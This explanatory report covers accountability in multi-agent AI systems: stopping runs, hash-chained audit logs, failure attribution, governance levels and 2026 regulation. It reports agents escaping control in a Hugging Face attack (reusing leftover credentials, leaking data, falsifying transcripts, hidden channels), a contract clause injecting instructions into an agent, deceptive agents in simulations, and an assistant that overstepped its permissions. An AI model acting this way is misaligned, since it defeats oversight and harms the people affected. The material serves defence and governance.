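OpenAI's *Control Room* describes this central system. It connects to every research job that runs a model, so staff don't have to search for the jobs one by one. If the system fails, the models' output stops too. This is a fail-safe default, but it means a fault in one system can interrupt all of the company's research.

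Cutting off the model is an efficient way to stop an agent because the harness then has no new steps to carry out. But programs the agent has already started, like the scripts Ash left running, may continue. A stop order should therefore also shut down the sandbox, block its network connection and cancel its credentials.

The 35 seconds also start only when someone decides to stop the run or an automatic rule triggers the stop. OpenAI's agents first ran code on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity eight days later, a delay that a faster stop would not have shortened.

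The purchasing firm can test its stop order by starting all its agents, along with a helper and a background script, then issuing the order and checking a minute later which are still active. It should repeat the test with the network down, since an order sent over the network may not arrive.

### What stopping cannot undo

Stopping a run doesn't retrieve data that agents have already copied. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol put some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data in a public dataset, where anyone could have downloaded it before it was removed. After AISI's incident, staff had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and notify the people the agents had contacted.

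Anything left in a shared store can help the next group of agents. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. The later agents ran on a different model, so shutting down the research model alone wouldn't have prevented this.

Stopping a run also doesn't remove what a model has learned. Wiping the first board deleted its messages, but the research model had already trained while that board was in use. OpenAI later stopped training and running models derived from the research model as well. Anderson adds that accounts of the incident will end up in future training data and could make agents slightly more likely to form such groups, but doesn't expect a large effect.

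A restart therefore needs its own check. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July before the people in charge understood what the agents were doing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* now argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run. The purchasing firm can use a shorter list. Before restarting, it should know what caused the problem, save a copy of the agents' files for investigators, replace every credential the agents could reach and empty the shared stores. It should then restore the agents' memories to a version saved before the problem began, since a single saved note could restart it.

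## Records that show what happened and who caused it

After a wrong order, the purchasing firm needs an audit log of its agents' actions and messages to find out which agent made the mistake and what led to it. Asking the agent isn't enough because, as Reid and colleagues warn, a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it acts.

### Tracing one wrong order

Suppose the office manager asks for printer paper one morning. By 10:01, the firm has ordered 40 packs from supplier 22 at £5.50 each, although it has a contract with supplier 9 for the same paper at £4.12. The mistake costs £55.20. The log has one entry for each action, with eight fields:

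| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or program | Reader, session 7 | Records | Buyer | Order software |
| Principal (the person it acts for) | Office manager | Office manager | Office manager | Office manager |
| Time | 9:00 | 9:30 | 10:00 | 10:01 |
| Input read | Supplier 22's email | Supplier 9's paper contract, supplier 22's toner contract | Quote of £5.50, contract price of £6.00 | Buyer's selection |
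| Action | Enter a quote of £5.50 | Enter a contract price of £6.00 | Select supplier 22 | Order 40 packs at £5.50 |
| Permission used | Add quotes | Read contracts, edit prices | Spend up to £500 | Send to listed suppliers |
| Resulting change | New quote on the form | Price changed from £4.12 to £6.00 | Quote accepted | £220 committed |
| Prompted by | Arrival of the email | Office manager's request | Entries 1 and 2 | Entry 3 |

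An investigator can start with the order and work backwards. Entry 4 leads to Buyer's selection. Buyer compared £5.50 with £6.00 and took the lower price, which was sensible given those figures. Reader had copied the quote correctly. The mistake is in entry 2, where Records opened two contracts, although it needed only one, and then replaced the right price with a wrong one. The investigator opens the second contract, supplier 22's for toner, and finds a clause that tells AI agents to record the price of paper as £6.00.

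If one field is missing from the log, a different question becomes unanswerable:

| Missing field | Question that nobody can answer |
|---|---|
| Agent or program | Did Records enter the £6.00, or did something else with access to the form? |
| Principal | Who wanted the paper, and who can decide whether to send it back? |
| Time | Did the price change before or after Buyer read it? |
| Input read | Did Records misread the paper contract, or did another document mislead it? |
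| Action | Did the firm order 40 packs at £5.50, or did the supplier change the terms? |
| Permission used | Was Records allowed to overwrite a price, or did it get round a check? |
| Resulting change | What was the price before, and did the new one take effect? |
| Prompted by | Which of the morning's quotes and price entries led to this order? |

Real logs often lack some of these fields. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct them. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the September 2026 draft of AIMS, one of the proposed identity standards, requires a log to include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log that met only this minimum could show that Buyer placed an order but not what it ordered or from whom.

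### How a hash chain reveals changes

Someone who wanted to hide the mistake could edit entry 2 of the log to read £4.12. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash is a fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from that entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

A toy version calculates each entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 10, adding the entry's price in pence, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

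| Entry | Price in pence | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 becomes 412 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 0 × 10 + 550 = 550 | 65 | 65 |
| 2 | 600 | 65 × 10 + 600 = 1,250 | 86 | 92 |
| 3 | 550 | 86 × 10 + 550 = 1,410 | 52 | 15 |

If someone changes only the price in entry 2, the stored fingerprint of 86 no longer matches the recalculated 92. A more careful forger would also replace the later fingerprints. The chain would then be consistent, but it would end in 15 instead of the original 52. Anyone who had kept the 52 elsewhere would know that someone had changed the log.

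The toy fingerprint is easy to defeat, because adding 97 pence to a price doesn't change it. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an audit log for agents that works this way, and warns that if someone rewrites the whole log, the change can be detected only with a copy of the latest fingerprint stored elsewhere.

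The firm therefore has to decide who keeps that copy and how often to update it. If it saves the fingerprint every midnight, someone could rewrite the day's entries at 11:00 p.m. without being caught. And if the firm keeps both the log and the copy, its suppliers still have to trust the firm. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about any log that an operator runs alone.

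### Records that were false from the start

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. It would protect the incorrect price of £6.00 that Records entered just as well as the correct one. It also can't reveal an action that never reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a logging system based on hash chains, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

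In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent whose harness kept a hash-chained record of its own work. They made the harness omit one of the model's replies from the record in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never wrote to it in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

Software can also leave gaps in its records when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. Tool calls were missing from its records in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and the records gave no sign of the omission.

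Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Given only the harness's record, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the fault the agent had worked on in 91% of runs. But when Dai and colleagues altered one item in each record, it detected only 49% of the changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 85%, but also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered records.

Agents may falsify records too. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts from the Hugging Face attack and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. The environment therefore has to record actions somewhere agents can't write to.

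### A second record

Dai and colleagues built such a record, which they call a ledger, outside the harness. It captures everything that passes between the harness and the model, every program the agent starts and every file it changes. Software then compares the ledger with the harness's own record. Anything that appears only in the ledger was omitted from the harness's record, and anything that appears only in the harness's record was invented or altered.

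The comparison found 64 of 66 planted changes in runs with GPT-5.5, using rules the researchers had fixed beforehand. It flagged none of the 84 unaltered records as containing invented text. The ledger has to be slightly larger than the records it checks, which most firms can afford.

One experiment showed the value of recording both kinds of activity. The harness changed a failed software test into a pass before either the model or the record received the result. The copy of the model's messages therefore contained the false pass, but the ledger also held the failure code from the test program itself, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a software test had failed. The coding tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so it is less certain how well the method would work for a group of agents over several weeks.

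None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. The purchasing firm already has some of the records it needs, though, because its mail system, order software and bank each keep their own. If the bank shows four payments and the agents' log shows three, the firm knows that a payment is missing from the log.

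### When the evidence is missing

A firm may also need to check a general claim, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the exact policy, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

A hypothetical firm requires prior approval for every external email with an attachment and records the approvals on a separate server. One email has a confirmation in the agent's own chat window but no approval on the server. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim that every such email was approved first. Another email was sent during an hour for which the server's log has been lost. It may have been approved, so Zhao would call the case undecidable rather than a breach.

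Proving that every email the agent sent in March was approved is much harder than disproving it. The firm would need an approval for each email and evidence that no email was missing from the records. A mail gateway that every message has to pass through could provide that evidence, but the agent's own log couldn't.

### Checking accusations of deception

Researchers can use a separate record to correct an automated judge, as Akkil and colleagues did for the deception figures in Emergence World. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for deception in every logged action in the five simulated towns, then checked its flags against the ledger of credit transfers and the logs of votes, proposals and actions.

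| Town | Confirmed | False | Unverifiable | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 12 | 7 | 9 | 28 |
| Gemini | 5 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Grok | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The ledger was most useful for checking claims about money. For example, an agent called Mira told others that it was dying and needed a credit when it had about 15. The classifier wrongly flagged some accurate complaints, including one about a theft and an arson, so agents were punished for reporting real crimes.

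The unverifiable flags shouldn't count as either lies or mistakes, so the true number of deceptive actions among the 28 flagged in the mixed town could be from 12 to 21. Among flags that the researchers could check, 63% were correct in both the mixed town and the Gemini town. The researchers might have been able to settle some of the unverifiable cases. For example, one agent boasted that it had rewritten the ledger. No entry contradicted the boast, but it was presumably false because no tool in the town allowed rewriting the ledger.

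In the Claude town, the audit confirmed 18 of the 29 flags. The other 11 concerned experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how others would react, and Akkil and colleagues left open whether those count as violations. The 29 flags came from only about six episodes, because the same lie told to five agents counted as five flags.

The audit lists 12 confirmed cases in the mixed town but attributes 10 to Gemini agents and another three to Grok agents, which makes 13. It also covered only the actions that the classifier had flagged, so it could not find deception that the classifier had missed.

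### Kinds of failure

Once the firm trusts its record, it still has to work out what went wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had six experts study failures in seven agent frameworks across more than 200 tasks. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 types of failure in three groups. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises what each group covers.

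| Group | Examples | What it might look like at the purchasing firm |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Agents depart from their task or role, or don't know when to stop | Buyer keeps asking for quotes after it has enough |
| Misalignment between agents | Agents ignore one another's input or lose the thread | Buyer overlooks a delivery date that Reader entered |
| Task verification | Checks are missing or wrong | Nobody compares a new contract price with the contract |

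The paper order belongs at least partly to the third group, because a simple check would have caught the £6.00. These groups help a designer decide what to fix, but they don't identify the agent responsible.

MAST also fits some environments better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that three of MAST's failure types, including lost conversation history, depend on agents sharing a process and don't arise when each agent has its own context. Agents with different owners also have problems that MAST doesn't cover, such as never discovering that another agent could have done part of the job.

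### Finding the responsible agent and step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistaken action a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, and letting everything afterwards adjust, would have made the task succeed. If there are several decisive errors, they count the earliest as the cause of the failure.

Two actions in the order for paper could pass this test. The order would have been right if Records had entered £4.12, or if Buyer had questioned the sudden price rise and asked someone to check. Under the rule, Records is to blame because it acted first.

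The Who&When benchmark applies this definition to 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. Language models given the logs identified the responsible agent with at most 53.5% accuracy and the exact step with at most 14.2%. On the most carefully built system in the set, the best accuracy for the step was under 9%.

Finding the agent that caused a failure is easier than finding the step, partly because one agent may act many times. A wrong guess about the step can therefore still point to the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. In a log where four agents each act ten times, a random guess has a 25% chance of picking the right agent and a 2.5% chance of picking the right step.

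The models in the original study are now old, and methods have improved. But *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) still found that every method it compared, including its own, was markedly less accurate at identifying the step that caused a failure than at identifying the agent responsible. Automated attribution can suggest where to look first, but it isn't accurate enough to decide whom to blame.

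People also find the task difficult. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 runs, or 27 minutes per run, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several defensible explanations, so a method that disagrees with the official answer isn't always wrong.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids some of this uncertainty by creating the failures. Its developers took successful runs, planted an error in each, and kept only those that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause (*ReCast*, 2026). Natural failures may be harder to explain, because they often build up from several small mistakes. *DeFA* (2026) reports that, even with planted errors, some runs have more than one acceptable answer.

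The purchasing firm can run a similar test on its own failures if it has saved the agents' inputs. It could replay Buyer's decision ten times with a contract price of £6.00 and ten times with £4.12, without sending any orders. The firm needs several replays because the model may choose differently each time. If Buyer picks supplier 22 nearly every time with the first price and hardly ever with the second, the price entry almost certainly caused the wrong order.

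### Outcomes with no single culprit

Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why it may be impossible to identify a culprit. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to recognise, or there may be no decisive step. Better records help with the first two but not the third.

Suppose £500 remains in the stationery budget. Three helper agents check the balance at the same moment, and each spends £200, for a total of £600. Undoing any one purchase would cut the total to £400, which is within budget, so under the test, all three agents are to blame. If a fourth helper also spends £200, the total is £800, and no agent is to blame under the test because undoing any one purchase would still leave the firm £100 over budget.

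Blaming the earliest purchase makes even less sense, because there was enough money for it. The software caused the problem by letting several agents spend the same balance without reserving the money first. The log should also record the environment's settings, such as spending rules and wake-up times, and any changes to them. Otherwise an investigator may keep looking for a bad agent when a default setting is at fault.

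Several agents can also share responsibility for an error that builds up gradually. In the AI Village, the group lost hours to a contact list that OpenAI's o3 had made up. Reid and colleagues add that Claude Sonnet, when asked to look up the list, created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed, without opening it or believing the people who corrected them. A log of who created the file, and from what source, would at least have shown that it had no source.

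### Messages that investigators can't see or read

Agents may communicate through a channel that nobody logs. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack shared files through outside services, so their main message board didn't contain everything they exchanged. The messages that investigators had were full of abbreviations and hard to understand without context. Wijk and colleagues interpreted them largely by tracing each message to the agents that wrote and read it.

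The firm can make its own agents easier to follow by requiring each handover to state the task, sender, recipient and relevant context in a fixed form. Reid and colleagues also suggest having software paraphrase messages before delivering them, which would destroy many hidden codes but not all. They warn that monitoring can encourage agents to hide what they mean if their goals conflict with the monitor's rules. So developers shouldn't use the monitor's scores to train the agents.

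Even if nobody can read a message, the log can record when it was sent, who sent and received it, and what the recipient did next. If two suppliers' agents exchange unreadable messages every week and raise their prices a minute later each time, the pattern is worth investigating, although it doesn't prove collusion. The firm has no right to see what suppliers' agents say to each other elsewhere, so its only records of outside agents may be the offers they send.

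### Full logs and privacy

A log of everything the agents read brings together data that the firm's new design keeps apart. It holds every supplier's quotes, the firm's contracts, and the personal details and any malicious instructions in emails. An agent with access to the log could therefore leak one supplier's prices to another. None of the three purchasing agents should be able to read it, and an agent that helps with investigations should have no way to send anything out.

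The firm can reduce the risk by encrypting the contents and storing only their fingerprints in the chain. The system in *aiAuthZ* later erases the encrypted contents but keeps the rest of each entry. The chain still passes its check because the software computed it from the fingerprints rather than the contents. *Agent Flight Recorder* also aims to let the operator reveal one event to an investigator without revealing the others.

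Fingerprints can still reveal predictable data. If someone knows that a contract price is between £3.00 and £5.00, there are only 201 possibilities, and a computer can fingerprint each one and find the match almost instantly. The software should add a long random number to the price before computing the fingerprint, keep that number secret, and delete it along with the price.

Deleting the contents also limits what an investigator can learn. The log would still show that Records opened supplier 22's toner contract at 9:30, but if no other copy of that version survived, nobody could read the clause that misled it. Zhao recommends that a second record keep only the fields needed to check a claim, with limits on who can read it and how long it is kept. That works for claims the firm has thought of in advance, such as the claim that a person approved each new supplier, but investigators often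 don't know beforehand which details will matter.

The firm could keep the full contents of records until it has paid the invoice and the time for disputes has passed, or longer if the law requires it. It could keep records of changes to contract prices for as long as the contract lasts. Deleting records sooner reduces privacy risk less than it seems to if the same emails remain in the inbox. It may also destroy evidence of problems that develop slowly, since an error that enters an agent's memory in March might not cause a wrong order until June.

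## Who sets the rules and who answers for failures

The purchasing firm can decide what its own agents record, but not what its suppliers' agents record. The firm's ability to prevent a failure, or to find out who caused one, depends on who sets the rules in the environment the agents share.

### One organisation, several or none

Reid and colleagues sort shared environments by the minimum governance that any two agents in them share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into one environment and accept common rules, which they negotiate or take from an operator such as a marketplace. In an open environment, no rules bind everyone, and an agent may have no information about who runs the agent it is dealing with.

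Their example of shared rules is a flight from Sydney to Singapore. It involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow the same international framework.

A firm chooses its level by deciding where its agents may work, but it can also change level by accident. If an agent in a marketplace follows a seller's link to an outside website, the marketplace's rules no longer protect it. AISI ran every agent in its hacking exercise, but once those agents could post on GitHub, they were also working in an open environment.

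### Four practices under strain

Reid and colleagues examine four practices across the three levels. Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents and people that caused it. Authorisation means making sure each agent acts within a mandate someone has given it. Oversight means people can follow what agents do and step in. Evaluation means testing whether the whole system is fit for its purpose, before and after it opens.

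| Practice | One organisation | Several under shared rules | No shared rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The firm connects its agents' logs | Members record their own agents' actions, and the operator joins the records | The firm has only its own log |
| Authorisation | The firm grants and cancels every permission | The firm limits its own agents, and the operator can delay deals | The firm limits its own agents |
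| Oversight | The firm can watch and stop every agent | The firm watches its own agents, and the operator watches the whole market | The firm watches its own agents, and nobody watches the whole |
| Evaluation | The firm tests all its agents together | Members and the operator run joint tests | The firm tests against sellers it has to simulate |

To make actions attributable under shared rules, Reid and colleagues suggest that each member sign its own agents' records. A signature stops the member from changing its account later, though it doesn't prove that the recorded action happened. In an open environment, a seller can cheat, disappear and return under a new name. A similar problem with websites eased when Let's Encrypt, a free service, began issuing the certificates that browsers check. Agents have no such issuer, and NIST's identity project is still at the planning stage.

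An agent can make an unauthorised deal with another party even after its firm has corrected its own mistake. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its agent spend $20,000 on servers, realises that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. The company could have prevented this by making the agent check again before committing. Once the deal is closed, the company has to rely on the marketplace's dispute process, because the seller may already have shipped the goods.

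Oversight is difficult even within one firm. If Buyer sends the office manager 120 requests a day and each takes five minutes to check properly, that is ten hours of work. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and planting known errors among the requests to see how many the reviewer catches.

In a larger market, some problems are invisible to every participant. Suppose one supplier cuts its price slightly and thousands of shopping agents switch to it at once. The supplier raises its price in response, and the agents all leave for the next supplier. Each agent has behaved sensibly, and no firm can see the pattern in its own logs. A marketplace operator could see it and slow trading down, but an open environment has no operator.

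Evaluation is harder because a firm can't put another company's agent in its own test. It can simulate sellers using copies of Buyer, but those copies probably behave like Buyer. Joint tests are better, though they can't prove that a seller's agent is honest, since it may behave well only during tests. Results also go out of date, because an agent that did well against a handful of rivals may face dozens six months later.

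### What the purchasing firm loses

Suppose Buyer orders 100 packs of paper when the office needs 10. At £4.12 a pack, the order costs £412, so the £500 spending limit doesn't stop it.

If the order goes to the firm's own warehouse, where another of its agents handles deliveries, the firm can cancel it, read both agents' records and replay the decision to find the fault.

If the order goes to a supplier in an online marketplace, the firm can still stop Buyer and read Buyer's log. But it can no longer cancel the sale by itself, inspect the seller's records or include the seller's agent in a replay. The marketplace could restore some of these powers. A 24-hour cooling-off period would let the firm cancel, and a duty to share records after a dispute would help it investigate.

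If Buyer finds the seller on the open web, the firm can't count on either and may not even know the seller's legal name. The spending limit still works, because it applies to Buyer rather than the seller, and it may be the only thing stopping Buyer from losing more than £500 on a single order.

Reid and colleagues describe two ways to work in such a place. The firm can restrict Buyer to a few harmless actions and treat every message as hostile, or it can give Buyer more freedom but let it deal only with agents that have adopted the same voluntary standards. The second option needs registers and reputation systems that are mostly immature. Payment companies already provide a small part of what is missing. For example, Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made the purchase.

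### Proposals for bounded agent economies

Researchers at Google DeepMind want people to design agent markets deliberately before open ones become too large to govern. *Virtual Agent Economies* (September 2025) classifies these markets by whether someone planned them and by how easily their effects pass into the human economy. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues set out safeguards for a planned market with a controlled boundary in *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025). They worry that human-level general intelligence could first appear in a network of narrower agents, where tests of individual models would not detect it. Most of their safeguards would also be useful in an ordinary market.

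| Safeguard | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Barrier | Agents get outside data only through approved gateways, and people check actions that affect the outside world |
| Identity | Each agent has a permanent cryptographic identifier tied to its legal owner |
| Fees | Agents pay for costs they impose on others, such as filling a shared database with repetitive text |
| Bonds | An agent deposits money before a high-stakes task and loses it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence |
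| Reputation | Agents that break trust quickly lose access |
| Circuit breakers | Unusual activity triggers higher charges, slower trading or a complete pause |
| Oversight | Several independent bodies can investigate and intervene |

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures still need development. They expect the layers to make up for one another's weaknesses, provided that the layers mostly fail for different reasons. They may not, because AI judges would help decide both whether a seller has done its job and whether it keeps its bond. A seller that can fool the judge could get paid, keep its bond and improve its reputation.

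The barrier is also likely to leak. OpenAI's package store was meant to be a controlled route into isolated sandboxes, but agents used it as a message board. Tomašev and colleagues recognise the underlying difficulty that a market has economic value only if it can affect the world outside it. They also doubt that human checks would keep up with a large volume of requests.

Central rules give a lot of power to whoever runs them. The body that keeps the identity register could shut a supplier out of the market. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or the agents themselves might take control of such infrastructure and disable its safeguards or use them as weapons. If separate bodies ran the register, judged disputes and decided when to pause trading, capturing one wouldn't be enough to control the whole system.

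Suppliers would also need a way to appeal penalties. This conflicts with another proposal, to keep the monitoring thresholds secret so that agents can't stay just below them. A supplier can hardly contest a penalty under a rule it isn't allowed to see. An independent reviewer who knows the rule could hear the appeal, but the supplier would have to trust the reviewer.

Reputation is easy to manipulate even when every identity is genuine. A supplier could fill 50 honest orders worth £20 each, collect 50 good reviews, then take a £5,000 payment and disappear. Tying agents to their owners would stop the supplier from inventing reviewers, but it wouldn't prevent this fraud because the reviews are real. Reid and colleagues add that language models tend to give praise too much weight when they pass on reports about one another. They found no reputation system in use that both resists fake identities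 and rewards agents for reporting bad experiences.

A £5,000 bond would cover a supplier that disappears, because the buyer is certain to notice. Cheating that is harder to detect needs a larger bond, just as a rarely imposed fine has to be large. If a supplier gains £5,000 by delivering thinner paper and the market detects this a quarter of the time, the bond has to exceed £20,000. A large supplier can leave that much on deposit, but a small one may have to leave the market. Stronger protection against cheating can therefore concentrate power further.

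These rules don't bind agents that stay outside, and an agent that intends harm has little reason to enter. Honest buyers may leave too. For example, checks, fees and insurance might raise the price of a pack of paper from £4.00 to £4.20. If Buyer looks only at the price, it will buy outside. But if one outside order in ten never arrives and the firm can't recover its money, each pack that does arrive costs £4.44 on average. The bounded market is then cheaper, but the firm will know this only if it tracks its losses.

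A bounded market therefore makes most sense where members already have a reason to join, such as access to large customers. For agents outside it, Tomašev and colleagues suggest international agreements that would deny misaligned agents a safe haven. Such agreements would take much longer to arrange than a marketplace's terms of use.

### Guidance and law in December 2026

Most official texts written specifically for agents are advice rather than law. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced the first version of its framework on 22 January. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, with an update on 5 June. The framework comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. Its central principle is that organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy.

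IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It also recommends checking whether reviewers are properly considering the requests, since one who answers within seconds and almost never refuses may have stopped reading them. In one of its case studies, the software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

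| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Resolve the request with the user, subject to audits of a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

When a firm uses another company's agents, IMDA advises it to settle in the contract who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. If the supplier won't provide features such as logs of the agent's actions, the firm should consider an alternative or give the agent less to do.

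The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, are more cautious. The US agency CISA (2026) announced their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), on 1 May. In it, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

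They illustrate the danger with a purchasing agent that has access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The purchasing firm's new design avoids much of this danger, but a strict reading of the advice might still rule out Records, since supplier contracts are sensitive. The firm could have a person enter the contract prices instead.

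The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires systems it classes as high-risk to log events automatically and to be designed so that people can understand, override and stop them. Organisations that deploy these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Buying paper is unlikely to count as high-risk, but screening job applicants generally does.

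The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A firm with a high-risk system should check which date applies to it before relying on a delay.

The Act assigns duties to the provider and the deployer of each system. This works less well when an interaction between two companies' agents causes harm, because both companies may have logged and supervised their own systems correctly.

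### Dividing responsibility

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a case in August. According to ABC News, an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

At least four parties could share responsibility in a case like this. One way to divide it is by what each party controlled, although a court may decide differently.

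| Party | What it controls | What it could reasonably answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, testing and what it tells customers | Dangerous behaviour that it knew about or should have found |
| Environment operator | Channels, default settings, access checks and the power to pause | Actions that its software should have refused |
| Deployer | The agent's task, tools and permissions | Giving the agent more power than it needed |
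| User | The request and any approvals | Asking for something improper or knowingly approving it |

On this basis, the gym's system should have refused an early booking and any attempt to remove another customer. The assistant's supplier should have made it ask before affecting someone else's place. The user seems least at fault. The customer who lost the place had no agreement with the user or, presumably, with the supplier, so the gym may be the only party that customer could easily complain to.

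One company can also hold several of these roles, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face attack. California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state accuses the company of endangering the public by building AI without safeguards, and alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result. These allegations are unproven. OpenAI's own timeline may matter in deciding whether the attack was foreseeable, because some staff saw the agents' message board weeks beforehand, but the leaders who restarted testing in July apparently didn't understand the board's significance.

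Whatever the result, the case may not show how courts would divide responsibility among several companies. OpenAI developed the model, built the environment and launched the agents, so no separate deployer or operator was involved.

Within an organisation, it helps to name a responsible person beforehand. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency advises government bodies to make a human accountable for what agents decide, including in multi-agent systems. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest attaching responsibility to a role, so that it doesn't depend on finding the agent that made the decisive mistake. If several agents together overspend the stationery budget, there may be no single purchase to blame, but the manager who owns the budget can still answer for it. The manager also needs the power to change the spending software, so that they can fix the problem and not only take the blame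 for it.

### Where nobody clearly answers

No such manager exists for some failures. When thousands of shopping agents destabilise a market, their owners may all have given reasonable instructions. An agent may also keep running after its owner has lost track of it. Reid and colleagues point out that in an open environment, no one has the authority to shut such an agent down everywhere.

Stopping a failure that spreads across several platforms would require cooperation between companies that have no agreed way to act together. It is also unclear whether a company that halted a shared service would have legal protection if the interruption harmed its customers, and fear of being sued may lead it to wait too long before halting the service.

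Insurance could compensate victims even if no one has settled who was to blame. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that insurers charge more for riskier agents and refuse those without adequate safeguards. But insurers need to know how often agents fail and what the failures cost. Reid and colleagues report that such data is scarce because companies discover many failures internally and have little reason to publish them. A marketplace could make incident reports a condition of membership, which would give insurers some data, but only about that marketplace.

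The purchasing firm can settle some of these questions with its regular suppliers by contract. The contract could state which record prevails when two agents disagree about a price, how long either side has to cancel, who pays for an agent's mistake, and whom to call to stop the other side's agent. The firm can't do this with a seller that Buyer has only just found, which is a good reason to keep those orders small.
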